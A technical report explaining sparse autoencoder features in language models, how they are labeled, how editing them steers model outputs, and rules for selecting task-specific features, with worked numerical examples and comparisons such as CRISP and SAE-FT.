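# Sparse autoencoder features as units for controlling language models, and what makes a feature specific to one task

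## What a sparse autoencoder feature is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts a language model's internal vectors into a form that people can read more easily. It rewrites each vector as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The few nonzero entries are the active features, and many of them track something a person can name, such as Arabic script, court cases or apostrophes. The method became established for language models in 2023. Researchers use features to inspect models and to steer them, which means changing what a model writes by raising or lowering a feature's value while the model runs.

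### Activations and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Almost all such models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. The activation has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and thousands in larger ones.

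*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of how these vectors build up. A token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream, so the activation halfway through the model is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Most of the SAEs relevant to this report take the residual stream as input.

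We have no reason to expect the individual numbers in the stream to mean anything by themselves, because we could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same outputs. The stream also has too few dimensions to give each neuron that writes to it a separate one. A layer's feed-forward part (the MLP) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

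### Superposition

Neurons have a better claim to be separate units, because each applies its own nonlinear function, but many of them fire on unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A label for such a neuron would have to list every kind of input, and changing the neuron's value would affect how the model handles all of them.

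The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in networks small enough to understand completely. In one experiment, a network learned to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was usually absent, it also stored others, in directions that were no longer at right angles. This overlap causes interference, because a feature that is present also produces weak false readings of the features whose directions overlap with its own. If features are rare, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the weak false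 readings. A model can therefore store rare concepts this way with little error, and language contains many rare concepts.

Superposition may not be the only reason neurons mix topics. Bricken's team also trained models in which very few neurons could fire at once, down to one at a time, which rules superposition out. The neurons still mixed topics, and a small calculation shows why. Take four equally likely contexts, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. Building a model whose neurons each respond to one topic therefore did not look promising. The alternative was to search a trained model's activations for better directions, without changing the model.

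### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE does this search with two steps:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation and z is the list of feature values, which is much longer than x. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function σ that sets most entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the set of these directions is called the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂, which is a bias plus the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their values in z. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of x that the SAE fails to rebuild.

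A feature has a detector in the encoder and a direction in the decoder, and the two can differ. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the decoder direction as the feature. The encoder's weights may partly serve to distinguish a signal from similar ones, so they may not represent the signal alone.

Training adjusts both matrices to lower a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

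The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, where S(z) is either the sum of the feature values (L1) or the number of nonzero ones (L0), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Designers fix every direction at length one. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that without this constraint, training could lower the L1 penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller, without increasing sparsity.

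This loss has no term for meaning or for any task. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that reconstructing activations well with few features is different from recovering the model's real structure. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE of unlimited size could give every activation its own feature. It would reconstruct perfectly with the sparsest possible codes, but nobody would learn anything from it.

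The common designs differ mainly in how they produce the zeros:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on an L1 penalty to push other small values there too, which also shrinks the values that remain.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- A JumpReLU SAE sets to zero every value below a threshold, which training learns separately for each feature.
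- A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss: the first few features must rebuild the activation without help, then a larger group that includes them must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary.

The Matryoshka rule can be combined with any of the other three. It pushes early features to be broad and later ones to add detail, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains. In Karvonen's tests, Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse on standard reconstruction measures but clearly better at keeping separate concepts in separate features, and this advantage grew with dictionary size. The second result probably matters more for editing one thing at a time. The design does not guarantee that a second training run will find the same features.

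### An example by hand

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and an SAE has three features with unit-length directions d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8). Three directions in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so this is a small example of superposition.

Let the encoder use the same three directions as its weights, with biases 0, 0 and −0.06, and let the decoder bias be zero. Now take the activation x = (1.3, 1.6). Before σ, the three scores are:

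- feature 1: 1.3
- feature 2: 1.6
- feature 3: 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.06 = 2

A TopK rule with k = 1 keeps only the largest value, so the code is z = (0, 0, 2). The decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the reconstruction error is (0.1, 0).

The code (1.3, 1.6, 0) rebuilds x exactly but uses two active features. Under an L0 penalty, the one-feature code has a loss of 0.01 + λ and the two-feature code has a loss of 2λ, so the one-feature code wins whenever λ is above 0.01. The size of λ therefore determines whether the same activation is coded as d3 alone or as d1 and d2 together.

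The code also depends on the SAE's design. A plain ReLU would have kept all three positive scores and rebuilt (2.5, 3.2), roughly double the activation. To produce the same code, a ReLU SAE would need different encoder weights or strongly negative biases. A Matryoshka SAE whose smaller group held only features 1 and 2 would have a large loss for the code (0, 0, 2), because the first two entries rebuild nothing.

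Features 1 and 2 are both zero here, although x extends a long way in each of their directions. A zero means that the SAE accounted for the activation some other way, so it does not show that the information is missing. Lamsiyah's survey gives the same warning about real dictionaries. The small leftover, (0.1, 0), points exactly along d1. If d1 stood for some concept, a trace of that concept would be in the error, where no feature value records it.

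### Where labels come from

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. Because a dictionary holds tens of thousands of them, people rarely name them by hand. Instead, researchers usually collect texts on which a feature fires, often the ones where it fires most strongly, and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. They then test the description. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model use the description to predict how strongly the feature would fire on other texts, and scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

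Those early scores were modest. Among the first five features in one layer of a Pythia model, GPT-4's description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one about words with the letter W scored 0.55. A description about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, slightly worse than a description with no predictive value. Later work mostly uses a simpler test, in which a model is given the description and a shuffled set of texts and predicts which texts make the feature fire. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses this test and reports that features which fire rarely tend to be easier to describe. It also notes that the field has no agreed measure of how good an SAE is.

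A feature's label is a hypothesis about when the feature fires, and even a good label can be incomplete. One example is the Arabic-script feature in Bricken and colleagues' model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature fires. That share is 98% where the feature fires strongly and only 25% where it barely fires, so someone who looked only at the strongest examples would see almost none of the other tokens. The feature also misses some Arabic. It did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", where a different feature fired instead. Bricken and colleagues chose this feature because it was easy to check, so a typical feature is likely to fit its label less well.

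A label can also be wrong without the collected texts showing it. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, looked for features in Llama 3.1 8B that fire on every sentence of a sample in a given language. Nearly all of these features also fired on strings of random tokens, and many seemed to track punctuation or spacing. Typically, fewer than five per language did not fire on the random tokens. Someone who saw only the Portuguese sentences might have labeled all the features found with them as Portuguese.

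Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for labels along these lines. Support is weak if a label rests on selected firing examples, stronger if the label predicts firing on new texts of both kinds, and stronger still if it holds up on near misses, which are texts that resemble examples of the concept but don't contain it. They also report that in several settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights got about as good automatic scores overall as SAEs trained on real ones. A high average score therefore does not prove that the features reflect anything the model learned. These tests also cover only when a feature fires, not what the model does with it.

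### The public dictionaries

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so most studies download existing ones. For some time the standard set was Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind, 2024), which has hundreds of SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Llama Scope, from the same year, covers Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the evidence about task features comes from these two releases, and so from models that are now much less capable than the best ones.

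Newer sets of SAEs include McDougall and colleagues' Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features. It uses JumpReLU with Matryoshka training and includes versions for the chat models. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team says it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. *Qwen-Scope* covers all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Its TopK SAEs keep 50 or 100 features per token from dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000.

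Each of these SAEs belongs to one layer of one model, and the same layer often has several, with different sizes and sparsity. Feature 6159 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 6159 in another. Reconstruction figures from different releases are also hard to compare directly, because the releases exclude different tokens or activations. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both Gemma sets and Llama Scope exclude the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. Qwen-Scope instead drops very large activations, without stating the cutoff.

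### Task, capability and behaviour

Studies of features often use "task", "capability" and "behaviour" interchangeably. A task is a defined set of prompts with a scoring rule. A capability is an ability that a model may use in many tasks. A behaviour is anything observable in the model's output, whether or not anyone scores it. For example, switching to Chinese halfway through an answer to an English prompt is a behaviour of a Qwen model. It becomes part of a task only once someone fixes the set of prompts and counts how often the model switches.

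Cunningham's team worked with a task called indirect object identification. Two people go to a shop, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The capability behind this behaviour, if there is just one, might be keeping track of who did what to whom, which a model also needs to summarise a story or explain a contract. Finding the features that matter for the shop sentences tells us about that task, but we would have to test whether the same features matter for explaining a contract.

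Two tasks can also look different but require the same capability. The Qwen Team give problems from two mathematics benchmarks, one about the percentage of blue spools of thread and the other about the percentage of red socks, whose arithmetic has the same structure. A feature for percentages could easily activate on both, so it would be odd to call it specific to either benchmark.

In the same work, the Qwen Team call each active feature a "micro-capability" and use the set of features that fire at the end of a benchmark's questions as a fingerprint of what the benchmark tests. This assumes that any feature that fires reflects a capability, so a feature for question marks counts as a micro-capability as much as a feature for percentages does.

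## Editing features, and why one might do so instead of changing weights

An SAE lets us edit a model without changing its weights. We change a value in the list of features, turn the list back into an activation, and let the model continue from there.

### The edit, step by step

The standard procedure comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who used it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. At every token it has five steps:

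1. Run the model up to the layer that the SAE covers and take the activation x.
2. Encode x into feature values z, decode them into x̂, and store the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
3. Change one value in z, which gives a new list z′.
4. Decode z′ and add e back, so that x′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec + e.
5. Put x′ in place of x and run the later layers as usual.

In the three-direction example, the activation was (1.3, 1.6), the code was (0, 0, 2) and the error was (0.1, 0). Ablating feature 3 means setting its value to 0. The decoder then returns (0, 0), and adding the error back gives an edited activation of (0.1, 0). If we instead clamp feature 3 to 5, which means fixing its value at 5, the decoder returns (3, 4) and the edited activation is (3.1, 4.0).

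Without the error term, the model's computation would change even if we edited nothing, because it would continue from (1.2, 1.6) instead of (1.3, 1.6). Real SAEs lose much more. The ones Templeton's team trained explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, so replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions could remove up to 35% of the variance. Any change in the output would then combine the effects of the edit and the SAE's errors.

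Keeping the error also makes the edit easy to describe. The decoder only adds up directions, so everything except the edited feature cancels out:

x′ = x + (z′_f − z_f) d_f

Here f is the edited feature and d_f is its direction. Every edit to a single feature is therefore a push along d_f, and the operations differ only in the size of the push.

### Ablating, clamping, scaling and adding

The table shows four edits to feature 3, first at the example token, where its value is 2, and then at a token where it is off.

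| Edit | New value | Push where the value is 2 | Push where the value is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate | 0 | −2 | none |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 | +3 | +5 |
| Scale by 2.5 | 2.5 × the old value | +3 | none |
| Add 3 | the old value + 3 | +3 | +3 |

Clamping to 5, scaling by 2.5 and adding 3 all take the example token to (3.1, 4.0). At the other token, scaling has no effect, adding pushes by 3 as it does everywhere, and clamping pushes by 5 because it sets the feature to the same value at every token.

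The difference between clamping a feature and adding to it matters most when the aim is to remove something. Ablation, which clamps the feature to zero, doesn't change tokens where the feature is already off. Adding −2 everywhere would also cancel the feature at the example token, but it would push the feature to −2 wherever it was off, a value the encoder never produces. Adding is easier to implement because it needs only the feature's direction, while clamping requires running the encoder at every token to calculate how far to push.

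Researchers use "steering" for several kinds of edit, and the strengths they report are not comparable. Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature to a multiple of the highest value it reached on the SAE's training data. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features to raw values from 100 to 575. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes its edit as adding a constant along the feature's direction. A strength of 5 can therefore be a large edit in one study and a negligible one in another.

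Some edits to a single feature have had striking effects. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. They also found a feature that fires on functions that add numbers. They clamped it to 5 times its maximum and asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. These demonstrations used individual prompts, so they show that an edit can change a computation but not how reliably.

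### Overlapping directions

Pushing the activation along one direction also moves it along every direction that overlaps with that one. In the example, d1 · d3 = 0.6. Clamping feature 3 from 2 to 5 moves the activation by 3 along d3, so the reading along d1 rises by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, from 1.3 to 3.1. Ablating feature 3 lowers the same reading from 1.3 to 0.1. If a later layer responds to d1, its input changes a lot in both cases, even though only feature 3 was edited.

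Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) state the same rule for real dictionaries in *Look Before You Steer*. Adding α along one feature's direction shifts another feature by about α times the cosine similarity of the two directions. For directions of length one, cosine similarity equals the dot product used above. They then tested whether this overlap predicts how hard a feature is to steer. For each of several hundred refusal-related features, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 prompts.

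Features with close neighbours mostly needed smaller steering coefficients. The rank correlation between closeness and coefficient size was strongest in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, at −0.55, and only between −0.16 and −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along one direction also activates neighbouring features that promote the same behaviour. If so, part of an edit's effect comes from features that nobody chose. Khan and colleagues did not measure what else the edits changed.

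An edit can spread to unrelated tasks even when feature directions barely overlap. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three features whose directions were nearly at right angles. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the output on those tasks to placeholder text. Random directions that distorted the activation by the same amount did not cause this damage, so the size of the distortion cannot explain it. Presumably the later layers need at least one of the three features, which we could not have learned from the angles between their directions.

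### What feature edits offer over a weight update

The usual alternative to editing features is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen examples and so changes its weights. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) treats steering as another way of adapting a model, and the two methods are mathematically close. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is the same as changing that layer's bias, so changing one bias vector would make the "add 3" edit permanent. This doesn't work for ablation or clamping, because the size of the change depends on the feature's value at each token. More generally, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) says that a steering change can be any function of the current activation, whereas fine-tuning adds a learned constant to the weights.

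The best argument for editing features instead of weights is that a feature has a label we can check before relying on it. Templeton's team checked a feature for errors in code. It fired on a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Editing the feature then had the effects we would expect from its label. When the team clamped it to 3 times its maximum, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have had without the bug.

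A weight update doesn't come with labels like those for features. LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that needs relatively few computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small add-on matrices. Even at a rank as low as 8, applying LoRA to a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix sets 65,536 numbers, and we mostly find out what they do by testing the finished model. A clamp requires choosing one feature and one value. This makes it simpler to specify, but its effects aren't necessarily smaller, since it can change every number in the activation and everything that later layers compute from it.

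We can also edit features without collecting examples of the behaviour we want. Templeton and colleagues compared seven feature edits with steering vectors built from one or two positive and negative examples each. The vectors worked about as well in two cases and did not steer the model usefully in the other five. The comparison is biased towards features, because the team chose seven cases where feature steering had already worked. They also thought that vectors built from more examples might do as well as features or better.

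Editing features also lets us control the strength of a change, because we can raise a feature's value step by step and stop once the output has changed enough. For 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed reasonably stable at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The best strength can differ between features, so Jørgensen and Hansen tuned it for each one. Their tuned edits came close to LoRA on a steering benchmark, though prompting the model still did better.

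Undoing a feature edit is trivial because the original weights never changed. A user can also undo or weaken fine-tuning by detaching a LoRA's matrices or scaling them down, and some methods average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. I would therefore count reversal and control over an edit's strength as conveniences of feature editing rather than as things that only features allow.

A stronger reason to edit features instead of weights is that a program can decide at each token whether to apply the edit, for example only in the model's reply, or only when a second feature is active. Anthropic listed both as ideas for later work, since its own edits applied to the user's question as well as to the answer.

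### What stands against feature edits

Feature editing requires access to the model's activations, so people who use a model only through a company's interface cannot do it unless the company offers it. It also requires an SAE for the model and layer being edited. Anthropic noted that training the SAE and editing the residual stream during use both take significant computation.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues argue in *CRISP* (2025) that a run-time edit offers no protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit, and the model still contains the knowledge the edit was meant to suppress. This is probably the decisive objection to run-time edits for a developer who wants to release a model that lacks some dangerous knowledge.

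Another problem is that editing a feature cannot remove what is in the reconstruction error, because step 4 adds the error back unchanged. In the example, the small trace of d1 in the error remains after we ablate feature 3. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites 2024 work showing that much of the error in real SAEs is predictable from the original activation. The error is therefore not just random noise, and some of it may well be information that the model uses.

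Edits also tend to push activations outside their usual range. Templeton's team typically had to clamp a feature beyond any value it reached in the training data to get interesting effects. They suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, when several related features would normally be active together. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times that maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model broke down, for instance by repeating one token indefinitely.

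The example gives some idea of why. Clamping feature 3 to 5 makes the activation about 2.5 times longer, from 2.06 to 5.06. Most current language models rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so a large addition along one direction makes everything else in the activation relatively smaller. Anthropic warned that additive edits may produce internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. It suggested multiplicative edits, which rescale only features that are already active, and projective edits, which remove everything along a direction. A projective edit would also remove the part of the error that lies along that direction, but it would affect correlated features too.

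Three methods try to keep the advantages of features while avoiding some of these problems. One looks for a better steering direction, and the other two use features to guide changes to the weights.

### SAE-Targeted Steering: choosing a vector by its effects

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, started from the observation that adding a feature's direction may not make a model write more of what the feature fires on. One feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but adding its direction makes the model write years. This makes sense because a year often comes next, but someone who wanted more months would not expect it.

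Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, measures what steering vectors do and then builds one with the desired effect. To measure a vector's effect, they generate text with the steered model, pass the text back through the model and the SAE, and average the feature values. Subtracting the averages for unsteered text gives a list y of changes, one per feature. They did this for 50,000 vectors, all of them directions from a larger SAE on the same layer, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the changes from the vector v:

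ŷ = vM + b

M_j, the column of M for feature j, is the direction with the largest predicted effect on that feature. The list b holds the changes that the formula predicts whatever the vector is. The direction that would most strengthen these shared changes is Mb, so the method subtracts it:

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − λ Mb / ‖Mb‖

with λ = 1 in all the experiments. The result, rescaled to length one, is the steering vector.

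This formula has no explicit penalty for moving other features, but the way Chalnev and colleagues collected the data discourages it. They scaled each of the 50,000 vectors until it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5. A vector that disturbs many features reaches that limit at a small scale, so its measured effect on any one feature is small, and the fitted M favours directions that disturb fewer other features. Solving instead for the vector that best produces a change in one feature and none in the rest did much worse, with an average score of 0.12 on the test below.

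The test was to make Gemma 2 2B write about nine topics, such as weddings, London or anger, starting from the words "I think". GPT-4o mini rated each text for topic and coherence, and the score is the product of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. At each method's best strength, the targeted vectors averaged 0.36, compared with 0.22 for a vector made from the difference in activations between positive and negative example prompts, and 0.13 for adding the feature's own direction. The gap between the targeted vectors and the feature's own direction was biggest for London, where they scored 0.54 and 0.01.

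On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the lead over the example-based vectors shrank to 0.34 against 0.25, and those vectors scored higher on four of the nine topics. Some of the coherence may also be an artefact, because subtracting Mb alone raised the coherence rating but also filled the texts with proper nouns, which the rating model may score higher. More importantly for editing one thing at a time, the test didn't measure whether the steered model could still do anything else, so "few side effects" here means only that the text was coherent and on the chosen topic.

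### CRISP: training the weights to suppress features

CRISP deals with the problem of public weights. It picks out features that fire more often and more strongly on a target text collection than on a harmless one, and then trains the model with LoRA so that those features stay low on the target text. The SAEs are needed for training only, and the finished model runs without them. The loss has three parts:

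L = α L_unlearn + β L_retain + γ L_coherence

- L_unlearn is the average value of the chosen features on the target text, plus a smaller term for the average of all features there.
- L_retain is the squared distance between the new and the original activations on harmless text from the same field.
- L_coherence is the same distance, measured at the last layer, on a few sentences about the target field, and its purpose is to keep the model fluent.

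Ablating a feature switches it off everywhere, while CRISP trains the model to keep the feature's activations low in one kind of text and unchanged in another.

Ashuach and colleagues tested the method on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. For biosecurity, the target text was abstracts on expert-level virology and the harmless text was general biology. They compared CRISP with two existing methods that do not use features. RMU pushes activations on the target text towards a fixed random direction, and ELM trains the model to respond as if the dangerous topic were a harmless one. Each method got 200 hyperparameter settings, and the best one on separate validation questions went through to the final test. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

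| Model | Hazardous questions (%, lower is better) | School and college biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |

CRISP removed the most targeted knowledge and did the least damage, although fluency on biological topics still fell by more than a third. It beat the other two methods by 5 to 34 points for biosecurity, across Llama and Gemma 2 2B, on an overall score that combines these measures with one for staying on topic. For cybersecurity, its lead was 3 to 9 points, and Gemma scored lower overall after editing than before.

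The labels of the suppressed features did not fully describe what activated them. In Gemma, one chosen feature was labeled as being about flowers and another as being about financial crises. Ashuach's team looked more closely and found that the first also fired on text about viral replication, and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism. Selecting features by label would have missed both, and ablating them would probably have affected text about flowers and finance as well. CRISP is better placed to avoid this side effect, but its harmless text was general biology, so L_retain did not directly protect those subjects.

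The argument for changing the weights was that an attacker could undo a run-time edit. But the tests used ordinary questions and did not include an attacker, so they don't show whether the knowledge is really gone. Ashuach's team say that some information may persist and that resistance to adversarial extraction remains an open question.

### SAE-FT: limiting fine-tuning to changes that features can express

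While CRISP uses features to remove something, SAE-FT uses them to restrict what fine-tuning changes as the model learns a new task. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) applies SAE-FT to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so the results may not carry over to language models.

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP to classify photos from ImageNet, a standard image collection, raised its accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.3%. But its average accuracy on four altered versions of the test, including sketches and unusually difficult photos, went from 59.5% to 59.1%. After fine-tuning, only 19% of the features in an SAE trained on the original model were preserved, and the SAE's reconstructions were worse than a vector of zeros. We therefore cannot always fine-tune a model first and then use the original SAE to find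 out what changed.

SAE-FT adds two penalties to the normal training loss. Let Δr be the change in an image's internal representation compared with the original model, and Δs the change in its feature values. The first penalty is

‖Δr − W_dec Δs‖²

which is zero when the change in features fully accounts for the change in the representation. The second penalty applies to any feature that is active now but was off for the same image in the original model. Together they push training towards turning existing features up or down.

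The earlier example shows how this differs from penalising large changes. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation (1.3, 1.6) one unit along d3, to (1.9, 2.4). The encoder now gives (0, 0, 3), the change in features explains the move exactly, and both penalties are zero. If the activation instead moves one unit at right angles to d3, to (2.1, 1.0), feature 1 becomes the largest and the code changes to (2.1, 0, 0). The first penalty is then 1.01, and the second also applies because feature 1 is newly active. A plain penalty on ‖Δr‖² would be 1 in both cases.

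The plain penalty did almost as well as SAE-FT. SAE-FT reached 82.9% on ImageNet and an average of 64.6% on the altered versions, against 82.8% and 64.5% for the plain penalty. Using features to keep the representations close to the original therefore added very little to the benefit of keeping them close at all, which accounted for nearly all of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. SAE-FT had a clearer advantage on photos from wildlife cameras, a task on which the original CLIP was very weak. SAE-FT scored 38.1 on images from new conditions, against 34.7 for the plain penalty, though its score varied by about 1.6 between runs.

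Using features mainly made the change easier to interpret. SAE-FT preserved 78% of the original features, compared with 67% under the plain penalty, and the old SAE still fitted the new model. Morelli and colleagues could therefore see how fine-tuning had changed the model's response to a single image, a pirate ship that the original model had classified as a schooner. The schooner feature was still active but weaker, and the pirate ship feature was now stronger than it.

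## Finding the features that a task uses

Before we can edit the features behind a task, we need a rule for picking them out of the SAE's dictionary. For nearly all such rules, we run the model on a collection of texts, encode the activations with the SAE, score each feature, and keep the highest-scoring features as the task set. The rules differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

A feature has a value at every token, but most scores are calculated from one value per text. Researchers use the average over the tokens, the maximum, or the value at the last token. If a feature fires only once in a long answer, it barely raises the average. The maximum tends to be higher for longer texts because the feature has more chances to fire. In the formulas below, z_j is the single value of feature j for a text.

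### Comparing task text with control text

The simplest score is the difference in mean activation:

Δa_j = (mean of z_j on task texts) − (mean of z_j on control texts)

Selecting features by the difference in their mean activation between two sets of texts favours features that take large values everywhere. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the difference by the feature's standard deviation, pooled over both sets. The result is Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size.

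We can also ignore how strongly a feature fires and count only how often:

Δf_j = (share of task texts on which j fires) − (share of control texts on which j fires)

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, used a closely related score to find features for following an instruction, such as "Translate the sentence to French". They built 800 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included the instruction. A feature's score is the share of pairs in which it is on with the instruction and off without it. They worded each instruction in six ways, across four languages, because a steering vector built from one wording barely worked when they rephrased the instruction.

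Steering with a single feature failed completely, even when the feature clearly fired on text about translation. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five features and peaked at 15, when the model at least partly followed the French instruction about 70% of the time and fully followed it about 25% of the time. Adding more features, up to 30, lowered accuracy.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) requires a feature to pass both tests. Its method, STA, keeps feature j only if Δa_j ≥ α and Δf_j ≥ β. The main experiments set each threshold at the top 35% of features, which is a loose filter, and another experiment used the top 4%.

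Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, limit how much a selected feature may fire on control text, which none of the scores above does. They wanted to remove knowledge about bioweapons without damaging anything else, so they dropped every feature that fired on more than a set share of control tokens, for example 1%, and ranked the rest by how often they fired on the task text. Their control text came from Wikipedia, so the rule does not protect subjects or formats that are rare there.

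### A worked example

Suppose we have measured three features on the same task and control texts:

| Feature | Fires on task texts | Fires on control texts | Mean on task texts | Mean on control texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 40% | 0.5% | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| C | 95% | 10% | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The rules disagree about which feature is best:

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
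| Difference in means | 4.0 | 1.19 | 2.8 | A first |
| Difference in frequency | 5 points | 39.5 points | 85 points | C first |
| Ratio of frequencies | 1.06 | 80 | 9.5 | B first |
| At most 1% on control text | 85% | 0.5% | 10% | only B kept |

STA's result depends on the thresholds. With α = 1 and β = 0.3 it keeps B and C, and raising α to 2 leaves only C. Cohen's d depends on how much each feature varies. If the standard deviation were 8 for A and 1.5 for C, d would be 0.5 for A and 1.9 for C, so C would rank above A, whereas the plain difference in means ranks A above C.

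Feature A is active almost everywhere and somewhat stronger in the task, as a feature for punctuation might be, so ablating it would change 85% of the control texts. Ablating B would change very few control texts, but it would also have no effect on 60% of the task texts. Ablating C would affect almost all the task texts, but it would also change 10% of the control texts. I would pick B if avoiding damage mattered most, and C if the edit had to work on nearly every prompt.

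### Language features from text in one language

Control text can also be meaningless. LangFIR, the method that Wong and colleagues used to find language features, needs sentences in one language only and compares them with strings of random tokens. With ρ_j as the share of samples on which feature j fires at least once, it selects

{ j : ρ_j ≥ τ on the language } minus { j : ρ_j ≥ τ on random tokens }

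By default τ is 1, so a feature has to fire on every one of 100 sentences.

Because the same cutoff applies to both task and control texts, a small change in it can change which features are selected. If the control texts in the example were random strings, τ = 0.8 would select C and reject A. Raising τ to 0.9 would select A, because A fires on 85% of the random strings, which is below the new cutoff. B could not qualify at cutoffs this high. The rule therefore works better for a property that every sample shares, such as being in Portuguese, than for a task whose prompts vary a lot.

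The selection worked well for languages. Wong and colleagues studied five languages in Llama 3.1 8B, and the top feature for each one except English fired strongly on that language and stayed near zero on the others. Removing the directions of a language's top two features, one layer at a time, raised prediction loss substantially for that language and hardly at all for the others, with the largest effects in later layers. Removing the English features did almost nothing, perhaps because the model's handling of English is mixed up with its general concepts.

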